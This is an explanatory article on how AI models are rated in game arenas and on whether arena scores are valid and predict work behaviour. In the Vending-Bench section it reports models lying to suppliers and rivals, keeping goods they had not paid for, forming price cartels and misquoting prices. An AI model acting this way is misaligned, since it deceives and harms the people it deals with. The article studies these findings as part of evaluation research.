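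The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each player a positive strength γ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Setting R = 400 log₁₀ γ converts a strength γ into an Elo rating R and makes the Bradley–Terry and Elo formulas identical.

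In practice, Elo and Bradley-Terry differ mainly in how evaluators calculate the ratings. Traditional Elo updates them after every game. With a typical step size of 20, a player who is 100 points ahead gains 7 points for a win and loses 13 for a loss. Recent games count most, which suits human players because their skill changes. A model's weights don't change between games, so Alyahya and colleagues fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once, and the order of the games makes no difference.

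TrueSkill, a system for matching players in online games, stores an estimate of each player's skill and a standard deviation for the uncertainty in that estimate. On *TextArena*, every newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3, so its skill could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 41. Each match changes a newcomer's rating much more than an established player's.

TrueSkill can also rate individuals who play in teams. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances and divides the credit for a result among them, changing the most uncertain ratings the most. This works only if the teams change, because no rating system can determine which of two models is better if they always play together.

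### How many games a ranking needs

Suppose two models play 100 games without draws and each wins 50. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. That corresponds to an Elo difference of up to about 70 points in either direction, so the models may be equally good or one may be well ahead.

A 35-point rating advantage corresponds to an expected score of 55%. About 400 games narrow the confidence interval on the score to 5 percentage points either way, just enough to distinguish 55% from an even score. But a player whose true rate is 55% will score below that in about half of such matches, so an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 780 games.

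If one side has an advantage and the same model always plays that side, the ranking will be biased, and playing more games won't correct it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. A model that always moved first would look about 80 rating points stronger than an equally good opponent. The advantage cancels out if each model moves first in half the games.

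Ranking players takes far more play in poker than in chess because luck decides much of each hand, and one big pot can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Evaluators measure results in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. If the standard deviation over 100 hands is 150 big blinds, the 95% interval after 20,000 hands is still plus or minus 21 big blinds per 100 hands. Distinguishing an advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands from luck would take about 350,000 hands.

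Duplicate deals remove some of the luck from poker matches. The models play a prepared series of hands, then play it again with seats and cards exchanged. If model A gets a pair of aces against B's kings the first time, B gets the aces the second time. The luck doesn't cancel completely, because the models may bet differently the second time. But if duplicate deals halved the standard deviation, the evaluator would need only a quarter as many hands for the same precision.

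*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used duplicate deals and 20,000 hands per pair of models, so each of the ten models played about 180,000 hands. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, ahead of o3 with 29.7. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. Even with this many hands, three models near the bottom, with results between −10 and −19, had overlapping intervals.

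TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 won a five-day tournament in 2025 in which nine models each played about 3,800 hands. With the standard deviation assumed above, the interval would be 48 big blinds either way, wider than the gap between first and sixth place in the larger test, so the result is weak evidence of which model plays best.

### Kaggle Game Arena

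Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with chess in August 2025. Eight language models played a knockout exhibition, which o3 won. Google did not count the exhibition towards the ranking, since a knockout can eliminate a good player after one unlucky match. For the ranking, every model played every other. Google announced over a hundred matches per pair, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers as saying 40 or more. o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and Grok 4 second with 1395.

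The public harness sends each model the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves. A model that makes an illegal move gets three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that each pair of models plays 40 games, with each model playing white in 20. The models always chose the Sicilian Defence when they were free to pick an opening, so the organisers added a second version that starts from one of 20 popular openings.

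*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, two of eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. A model's results depend heavily on its role and its teammates, so Elo would mix skill with luck in how these are assigned. The organisers instead used about 31,500 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. At that time, Gemini 3 Pro led in both chess and Werewolf but came eighth out of ten in poker.

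By November 2026 the arena had a combined ranking of 39 models from four companies, based on 147,015 matches in ten games. They include chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game, but not Werewolf. Plomecka and colleagues give these ratings:

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
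| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69–86 |

The Elo formula gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected score of 59% against Gemini 4 Argon and 88% against GPT-6 Luna. The intervals for the second- and third-place systems overlap by about two thirds, so their order is uncertain.

Each of the ten games has the same total weight. Otherwise poker and bargaining, which account for 40% of the matches, would dominate the ranking. But only 28 of the models have played poker, and the poker data end on 8 October, so the rating of a newer model such as Gemini 4 Carbon is based on the other games. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players can see the full state of play, so half the weight goes to fairly similar skills.

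Google runs the arena and its models hold the top two places, so outside evidence is valuable. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent ranking, also placed Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models in November. This is only modest support, because the ranking covers only chess and the model's rating is based on 13 games, with an interval more than 400 points wide.

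A combined rating can also hide large differences between games. In an earlier version of Google's ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart. Opus 5 was stronger on most of the board games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches.

#### Spending matches where they matter

Thirty-nine models make 741 pairs, too many for a full set of matches in every game. The arena now uses a scheduler that begins to reduce a pair's further matches once its estimated certainty about which model is better passes 95%. Pairs within 40 rating points played 96% of the maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%.

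Plomecka and colleagues calculate that this saved 61.7% of the matches, or at least 53.3% after correcting for a counting error in the two team games. The evaluation still cost $1.44 million, nearly three quarters of it for poker. To check the scheduler's accuracy, they applied it to a completed chess tournament with 18 models. It used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and produced almost the same ranking, with the same top five every time. They haven't repeated this check with complete results from a noisier game such as poker.

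### TextArena's games and human players

*TextArena* has a much wider range of games, with 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. Players have a separate rating for each game, according to TextArena's website. People can also play against the models online, and the ranking treats all human players as a single player called Humanity.

Humanity's rating gives the ranking a human reference point, which Game Arena's combined ranking lacks. The reference point is vague because the rating depends on who visits the site and mixes experts with people trying a game for the first time, so a model ranked above Humanity may still lose to any competent player.

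### When a ranking misleads

#### Cycles

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If every pair plays 100 games, each player wins 100 of its 200, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match, when one player in each pair actually wins 70% of the time.

Elo can't represent a cycle because it summarises each player's strength in one number, as *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that Elo still has a unique set of ratings to settle around when results don't fit its assumptions, so stable ratings don't show that the assumptions hold. Evaluators should also publish the results for each pair, because readers can only discover the problem from those.

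In a similar surprise, GPT-5 mini came last overall in poker but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places higher. The ranking is based on chips rather than matches, and a player can win many matches narrowly while losing a few heavily, so this isn't necessarily a cycle. Conversely, Grok 4 came third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

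#### Copies in the pool

If a second copy of B is added to the cycle, A has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. Each copy still loses to A 70% of the time and beats C 70% of the time, and the two copies score 50% against each other. With equal numbers of games for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model puts A 35 points above B and C 35 points below B. With ten copies of B, A leads C by almost 220 points, so the ratings predict that A will score 78% against C, but A still scores only 30%.

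Extra copies of B change the Bradley-Terry ratings only because a single strength per player can't explain all the results. A plain average, such as chips won per hand, would change even if it could. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how redundant players can distort Elo ratings and notes that game-theoretic ratings avoid this in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

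Real pools contain closely related models, if not exact copies. Game Arena's November ranking has 14 models from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic. If models from one company share a weakness, an opponent that exploits it gains rating points against all of them. This problem is more likely in TextArena, which encourages researchers to enter variants of a model under separate names.

#### Forfeits counted as weak play

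A loss by checkmate and a loss by illegal move count the same in a rating. *ChessArena* (2025) lists them separately. In its Blitz mode, GPT-4.1 lost 38 games without a list of legal moves, 34 of them by forfeit. With the list, it lost 44, 12 of them by forfeit. The loss totals alone don't show this change in how the model usually lost.

ChessBenchLLM ranks 70 language model entries below random-bot, a program that presumably picks random legal moves. GPT-4 is among them, and 13% of its moves were illegal on the first attempt. It's hard to play chess worse than at random, so illegal moves probably explain many of these low ratings.

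*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, separates the two kinds of failure. It first estimates the chance that a game ends prematurely, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then the chances of a win, draw or loss among the games that finish properly. Here, *reliability* means avoiding premature endings, a narrower sense than the consistency of a score, and *proficiency* means winning games that finish properly. Both estimates use the same small set of underlying skills to describe the models and the games. The researchers fitted this framework to about 38,000 TextArena matches, which cover 57 models and 30 games and include human players.

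The separation can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models play the same opponent, which never forfeits, and there are no draws:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Games finished properly | 70% | 98% |
| Wins among finished games | 60% | 45% |
| Wins among all games | 42% | 44% |

An ordinary rating puts B slightly ahead. A is better at the game itself, and a harness that lists the legal moves might put A first. A company that can't change the harness should still prefer B, because a model that times out in three games out of ten is little use however well it plays the rest.

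The two qualities are hard to separate completely. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that illegal chess moves were concentrated late in the game, especially among weaker models, whose positions were also getting worse. If a model forfeits mainly when it is already losing, leaving out those games overstates its proficiency. An illegal move can also reflect a failure to keep track of the board, which is part of playing chess. Evaluators should therefore report forfeits separately and check the positions where they occurred before attributing them to the format.

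### Whether the best player is good enough

Even an accurate ranking can't show whether the best player is good enough for a particular purpose. In the first Game Arena chess ranking, o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, while Chessdom gives a minimum rating of 3000 for entering the top computer-chess championship.

Opponents of known strength, such as the chess programs with fixed ratings in ChessBenchLLM's list, give the ratings a fixed reference point, but the evaluator still has to decide what level the job requires. For example, a company choosing a negotiating assistant needs to know how often the assistant will agree to a price above the company's limit. A ranking doesn't show this, because one model can come first even if every model in the pool exceeds the limit in one negotiation out of ten.

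## Checking whether the score measures the criterion

A model can consistently come first in an arena for reasons that have little to do with the criterion. The arena may leave out part of the criterion, which psychometricians call construct underrepresentation, or the score may depend on something other than the criterion, which they call construct-irrelevant variance.

Suppose that in an arena for negotiating skill, each pair of systems meets only once. A system that bluffs and breaks its promises may get excellent deals, because it never again meets anyone it has cheated. Real buyers and suppliers deal with one another for years, so the arena fails to test whether a system can keep the other side's trust. Statistical analysis of the scores can't reveal this gap, because the scores reflect only the behaviour that the arena tests. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the arena with a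 description of the job, preferably one that experienced negotiators wrote before they saw the arena.

The data often show when a score depends on something other than the criterion. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI Task 15, a static benchmark for simple deduction. One question says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All the questions need the same kind of deduction, so it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. But when the researchers grouped the questions by the pattern of models' results on them, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores probably depend partly on which animals a model tends to name as frightening.

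### Perception or planning in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to assess four abilities: exploring, modelling how a game works, working out its goal, and planning and carrying out a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the challenge should lie in reasoning rather than perception. It also concludes that perception doesn't limit leading models, because Claude Opus 4.6 could win one game with the right harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. If so, a system could score low because it can't make out the board, even if it would otherwise learn the games quickly.

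Banwait's most striking evidence comes from the first level of the game ls20. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the board as rows of numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received an image, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. People need about 10. This was a single trial, and the designers made the level easy as a tutorial, so the level required little planning. The paper also reports ranges, although one trial should produce one number.

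On a harder level of the same game, the model failed with screenshots alone but won in 6 actions once it had a briefing on what each object did and how the game worked. This is fair evidence that planning wasn't the obstacle, but it only weakly supports the claim that perception was, because the briefing supplied the rules, and working out the rules is one of the abilities the game is meant to test. Part of the dispute is about words, since Banwait counts any wrong belief about what an object "is or does" as a failure of perception, while *ARC-AGI-3* would count a wrong belief about what an object does as a failure of modelling.

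Banwait also compared ways of presenting the opening screens of two games, using an answer key written in advance. A plain text description of the board got 3 points out of 28, and a briefing that combined a map, measured facts and guesses about each object's role got 25. The grader knew which presentation was which. The key gave points for identifying the player, the goal and the gauges, which the briefing names, so a large gain is unsurprising. On 23 other games, the program that writes the briefing reproduced the board perfectly but correctly identified the player in only 6 of the 14 games that use a keyboard.

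The full-length runs give the perception theory less support. With the briefing off, Banwait's system completed 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59.4. With it on, the system completed 138 levels but scored 63.5, using fewer actions on the levels it completed. The two runs also differed in length, memory settings and safeguards, and Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive.

In the run without the briefing, 72% of the lost points came from levels the system never completed. Banwait attributes these failures to misperception, partly because the system changed its stated goal a median of eight times on the levels where it got stuck. But the goal changes alone don't show misperception, since a player who sees every object clearly can still misjudge the goal.

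Other researchers attribute failures on ARC-AGI-3 to causes other than perception. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent may settle too early on a wrong model of the game and then keep building on it. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) describes agents that chose a plan from the first screen and followed it into a dead end. Results from the VISTA harness are mixed on the role of perception. GPT-5.6 Sol played about as well from text grids as from images, but scored 15 points lower when the same games appeared in three dimensions.

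#### An experiment that could settle it

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated perception from reasoning on static puzzles. A model first described each image separately, so that the description couldn't give away the rule connecting the images. The same model or another then tried to solve the puzzle with these descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of causal reasoning, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% unaided, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the gap between the two models on that test came from perception.

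The extra description step also gives a model more opportunity to think, which may explain part of the gain when it uses its own descriptions. This is less of a concern for the jump from 34.5% to 82.5%, because both set-ups had a description step. All these models are now old, and the puzzles involve no exploration.

A similar experiment on ARC-AGI-3 would give the same model two kinds of help, separately and together. One is an exact list of the objects on the board and their movements, produced from the game's code, with no hint of what they do. The other is a statement of the rules and the goal. The three explanations predict different results:

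| What the model receives | Perception is the obstacle | Learning the rules is the obstacle | Planning is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary board | Low score | Low score | Low score |
| The board and the list of objects | High score | Low score | Low score |
| The board, the rules and the goal | Low score | High score | Low score |
| The board and both kinds of help | High score | High score | Low score |

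The test should use games the models haven't seen, several runs of each game, and more than one model, since the answer may well differ between models. Until someone runs this test, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show which of the three obstacles a model faces.

### The exercise effect

Personnel psychologists have struggled with a similar problem for decades. In an assessment centre, job candidates do several exercises, such as a group discussion or a mock interrogation, and trained assessors rate them on the same qualities in each one. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) traces the method to the German military of the late 1920s. During the Second World War, the American intelligence service used it to select spies. Candidates had to build a small structure while stooges criticised and undermined them.

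If the ratings measure leadership, a candidate who leads well in the discussion should usually lead well in the other exercises too. In 1982 Sackett and Dreher tested this on ratings from three assessment centres. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that explain the correlations among many scores. The factors matched the exercises instead of the qualities. A candidate's ratings for two qualities in one exercise tend to be more alike than the ratings for one quality in two exercises, a pattern known as the exercise effect.

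Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and the three centres unrepresentative. *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* answered them with two new data sets and three studies by other researchers, and found that exercises again influenced ratings most. Fleenor's *Constructs and developmental assessment centers* found the same pattern among 102 public-sector managers. Organisers have tried giving assessors less to keep track of, training them to a common standard, and having them agree on ratings only after the last exercise, but the effect persisted.

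Dewberry relies mainly on four later studies that divide the variation in assessment centre ratings among its possible sources, including the candidate's general performance, the exercise, the quality being rated and the assessor. The centres followed recommended practice, and the samples ranged from 199 applicants for retail and customer-service jobs in New Zealand to 2,917 British police officers seeking promotion. General performance accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. Dewberry concludes that assessment centres measure general performance and performance in particular exercises, but not stable qualities such as leadership.

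This conclusion is controversial. When the psychologist Charles Lance argued in 2008 that organisations should stop trying to measure such qualities this way, almost all the specialists who replied disagreed. The exercises can still be useful despite the exercise effect. A person may really lead better in a discussion than in a crisis, and *THE DIMENSIONS WITHIN EXERCISES APPROACH* notes that many studies find assessment centres predict managers' performance. But if the ratings are mislabelled, a company that sends a manager on a leadership course because of a low leadership rating may be addressing the wrong problem.

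Medical schools call a related problem *case specificity*. In a clinical skills examination, students move between short stations, each with a different patient, often an actor. A student who takes an excellent history from a patient with chest pain may take a poor one from a patient with a rash, partly because good questions depend on knowledge of the disease. Performance on one case is therefore a poor predictor of performance on another, even when both test the same skill, so examiners use many stations.

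### A check with two criteria and two arenas

An evaluator can look for the exercise effect by scoring at least two criteria in at least two arenas. Suppose 100 AI systems go through the service-date arena and a second arena in which they order spare parts for a factory. Both arenas score how well a system finds information and how well it respects authority. The correlations across the 100 systems are as follows:

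| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same criterion, different arenas | 0.25 |
| Different criteria, same arena | 0.60 |
| Different criteria, different arenas | 0.20 |

Scores for the same criterion should agree across arenas, which psychometricians call *convergent validity*. Scores for different criteria should agree less, which they call *discriminant validity*. But here, a system's score for finding information when ordering parts predicts its score for respecting authority in that arena better than its score for respecting authority in the other arena does. The scores therefore don't fully support the labels "finding information" and "respecting authority".

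Perhaps the two abilities really do go together, so that a capable system is good at both. But then they should also go together across arenas, where the correlation is only 0.20. A simple model shows how little is left for the labels. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, made up of independent parts for general ability (G), the criterion (C), the arena (A) and everything else, and that these parts are the same size for all four scores. Scores for different criteria in different arenas share only general ability, so

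$$G = 0.20, \qquad G + C = 0.25, \qquad G + A = 0.60$$

This gives C = 0.05 and A = 0.40. The criterion accounts for 5% of the variation between systems, the arena for 40%, and luck and other causes for 35%.

Before giving up the labels, the evaluator should rule out some less serious causes. If both criteria come from the same run, one unlucky event can lower both scores. A system that never finds the merger agreement may fail to ask for approval because it doesn't know it needs it. Scoring each criterion on different runs removes the effect of luck. If one judge marks both criteria, a good impression on one may also raise the mark on the other, so different judges should mark them. A correlation across arenas can also be low because nearly every system gets full marks in one of them.

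The check needs many systems. With 20 systems, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.22 to 0.62, which includes 0.60. With 100, it runs from 0.06 to 0.43. Even 100 systems may provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would, because closely related systems tend to succeed and fail together.

### How many scenarios are enough

Case specificity means that an evaluator needs several scenarios for each criterion. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many. If one scenario has reliability ρ, meaning that scores on two comparable scenarios correlate at ρ, then the average over k such scenarios has reliability

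$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

If each scenario has a reliability of ρ = 0.2, four scenarios give a combined reliability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, and sixteen give 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes 36. If better scenarios each have a reliability of 0.4, six are enough to reach 0.8, so improving the scenarios can take less work than adding more.

It's tempting to run one scenario sixteen times instead, because that takes no design work. Repetition averages out luck, but it keeps whatever is peculiar to the scenario. Suppose 20% of the variation in scores comes from differences between systems that show up in every scenario, 50% from how well each system happens to suit the particular scenario, and 30% from luck in the run. An evaluator can then spend sixteen runs per system in several ways:

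| Scenarios | Runs of each | Reliability across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 |

Even unlimited runs of the single scenario would raise the reliability only to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The result could mislead because it looks very dependable. If the evaluator ran the same scenario another sixteen times, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.97. That correlation measures how consistently the systems handle this one scenario, and is little guide to how they would handle the next.

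New scenarios have to differ in more than names and dates. For example, a service-date arena with eight other workers and the same misleading payroll record is close to a repeat, while one in which a colleague has the right date but may not share it is a new scenario for the same criterion.

Adding scenarios also can't correct a wrong label, because averaging gives more weight to whatever the scenarios have in common. If all sixteen present the board in a way that is hard for a model to read, their average will reliably measure, among other things, how well the model reads the board. In the example with two criteria, averaging over many arenas would remove the part of the score specific to each arena, leaving four fifths of the variation to come from general ability (G) and one fifth from the criterion (C).

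### A study of 4,395 models

General ability seriously complicates validity checks for AI because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined this using results for 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The rank correlation between scores on two sets averaged 0.64.

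Kearns began with an ordinary factor analysis, which represents a model's scores x as

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here f contains the model's factors, L shows how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e is the error specific to each set of questions. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the sets shared. It also rose with the models' size, measured in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), although the analysis did not include size. An evaluator who called this factor "reasoning" might largely be measuring how big the models are.

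Kearns then proposed a *structured capabilities model*, which lets each factor depend on the logarithm of the AI model's size. It also relates factors to scores by an S-shaped curve, because scores level off at chance and at full marks. With these changes, three factors replaced the single dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, grasping meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

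Kearns takes this as a sign that the general factor was an illusion produced by size. The results only partly support that. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve, rather than the size adjustment, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, their average correlation was still 0.48, so size can't be the only reason that scores on the different sets of questions are correlated.

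The new model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity. Kearns also tested whether the model's factors could predict the highest scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement came from one set of questions.

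The sample is very large by the standards of arena research, but many of the models may be closely related. Kearns notes that an earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas the new analysis kept all 4,395. The questions are static and artificial, so the three factors may not appear in arenas.

Evaluators can still separate general ability from the criterion by using results on a broad static benchmark in place of model size, which companies often don't publish. If models' scores for respecting authority agree across arenas only because stronger models do better everywhere, the agreement will largely disappear among models with similar benchmark results.

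### Do human concepts fit AI systems?

These checks and criteria such as tact or teamwork all draw on the study of people. Kearns warns against applying whole theories of human ability to language models. People don't memorise millions of web pages, and no single design figure predicts how well a person will do on most tests. An employee who notices that a colleague's illness is confidential will usually keep quiet about it, while an AI system might state the rule correctly and break it two messages later. Using "discretion" to mean both recognising the rule and following it makes sense for people but could be misleading for the system.

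*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* offers some evidence for this worry from MMLU-Pro, a static benchmark that sorts its questions by school and university subject. The factors that best explained differences between models seemed to follow kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or applying ideas to a case, rather than subjects. Questions within a single subject, such as physics or psychology, could depend on quite different factors. A language model proposed the names of the factors and researchers revised them, so the names are tentative, but the mismatch with the subjects doesn't depend on them.

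Correlations have another weakness with AI, because they depend on which systems are in the sample, and language models have no natural population to sample from. Companies release the models that did well in their own tests, and next year's models may succeed and fail in different combinations.

The objection is strongest against claims about a general quality. A hospital that needs an assistant to keep patients' details confidential can test for that in many situations typical of its work, without assuming that the assistant has a human-like trait of discretion. The result then applies to those situations. An evaluator who wants to say that the assistant is discreet in general needs results that agree across arenas.

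Evaluators can also test a single system by experiment, which requires no population of systems. They can run two versions of the service-date arena that differ only in one respect: in the first, the worker's sick leave is confidential, and in the second, the worker has asked the HR department to tell former colleagues about it. A system that respects confidentiality should not mention the leave in the first version but may in the second. A system that mentions it in neither may be avoiding the subject of health, and one that mentions it in both isn't responding to the rule.

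### The checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure early on can save the cost of testing dozens of systems.

1. Write down the claim that the score should support. Ask people who do the work what good performance includes, and compare their answers with the indicators. If something important is missing, add it or narrow the claim.
2. Remove one unwanted demand at a time, for example by supplying a clear list of what is on the screen. If scores rise sharply, they partly measure that demand.
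3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, colours or the order of files. The scores should stay about the same.
4. Change the feature that the criterion is about and keep everything else fixed, as with the sick leave. The behaviour should change.
5. Run a few scenarios several times each to separate luck from the peculiarities of a scenario. Then use the Spearman-Brown formula to decide how many scenarios the full test needs.
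6. Score at least two criteria in at least two arenas, on separate runs and with as many unrelated systems as possible, and compare the correlations.
7. Repeat the comparison among systems of similar general ability.

Scores for different criteria in one arena may clearly agree more than scores for the same criterion in different arenas, as with 0.60 and 0.25. If that pattern still holds with separate runs and separate judges, a claim about the criterion should stop at step 6. The evaluator can still publish the result as performance in the service-date arena, but shouldn't call it a measure of respect for authority.

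## Checking whether the score predicts behaviour outside the game

An arena can measure its criterion well and still predict poorly what a system will do at work. To establish predictive validity, an evaluator has to compare scores with results from outside the arena. Such comparisons are still rare for AI systems.

### Three claims

A company that sees a good score in the service-date arena may draw three different conclusions about the system, and each needs its own evidence.

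| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success in similar games | It will also do well in the arena where systems order spare parts | Scores from arenas that played no part in developing the system or the test |
| Success in real work | It will find the right dates in a real HR department | Results on real cases, checked by people who can establish the answer |
| Acceptable conduct in real work | It will keep an employee's illness confidential there | Records of what it wrote and did on real cases, including the successful ones |

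Even the first claim can fail between closely related games. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices, and its score is the money it has after a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models on both versions. GPT-6 Sol came first in each. Grok 4.7 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by about $1,300 when each played alone, but finished $164 behind it in the competitive version. The reversal may be luck, since there were only six solo runs per model and four competitive games. Three models are also too few to show how well one version predicts the other.

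*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The index may still rank models correctly by usefulness at work, but a high rank doesn't mean that a model can do the job.

The third claim needs separate evidence because a model's success does not always indicate how it behaves. In the September results, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

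| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected collusion about thirty times |

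A buyer who saw only the balances couldn't tell that the two best models differed in honesty. A conduct score from another test may not fill that gap. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios rated Opus 5.5 better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure, which fits its refusal to join cartels. But a model can be better than its predecessors and still deceive. In one run of the vending simulation, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices.

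### From Werewolf to the office

When Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026, Kelly wrote that the game tests the "soft skills" that AI assistants will need in companies. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Results in Werewolf depend mainly on how well a model communicates, negotiates and deals with ambiguity.
2. Assistants need these skills at work.
3. A model that has these skills in Werewolf also has them at work.
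4. Therefore, a model that does better in Werewolf will be a better assistant, other things being equal.

Kelly supports the first premise with examples in which the leading Gemini models noticed that a player's public claims didn't match their votes, and used this to win over teammates. The examples show that the models can do this, but not how much of their success comes from it. A model might also win because its training data included a lot of Werewolf strategy (a form of contamination) or because weaker models play carelessly.

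Few would dispute the second premise, but it leaves out much of what an assistant needs. The organisational conditions that Barres and colleagues list include scattered information, conflicting aims and the need for a manager's approval. Werewolf has the first two but not the third.

The third premise is the weakest. Werewolf players know that some of the others are lying, so suspicion helps them win. In an office, a colleague whose figure disagrees with the records has usually made a mistake. If an assistant used its Werewolf skills and treated the forgetful payroll clerk in the leave scenario as a suspect, people would not want to work with it. Research on assessment centres gives another reason for doubt. Even when the candidates are people, ratings of the same quality in two exercises often agree poorly.

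Kelly gives no evidence that Werewolf results predict performance at work. The closest research is *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, which estimates the underlying skills of 57 models from their TextArena matches. These estimates can help predict performance on other tasks, such as solving mathematical problems. The abstract gives no figure for how accurate the predictions are, and mathematics is very different from office work.

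#### When every newer model is better

Even a strong correlation between game scores and work results could be misleading. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so across a mixture of old and new models almost any two tests will agree to some extent. Evaluators can estimate what remains after accounting for general ability with a partial correlation:

$$r_{GW \cdot A} = \frac{r_{GW} - r_{GA}\, r_{WA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{WA}^2)}}$$

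Suppose the game score correlates with performance at work at 0.6, and both correlate at 0.7 with general ability, measured for example by a broad static benchmark. Controlling for general ability, the partial correlation between game score and work performance is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.22. With 57 independent models, the 95% interval for the original correlation runs from 0.40 to 0.74, which looks convincing. The interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.45, so the game may add nothing to what the evaluator already knew from the benchmark.

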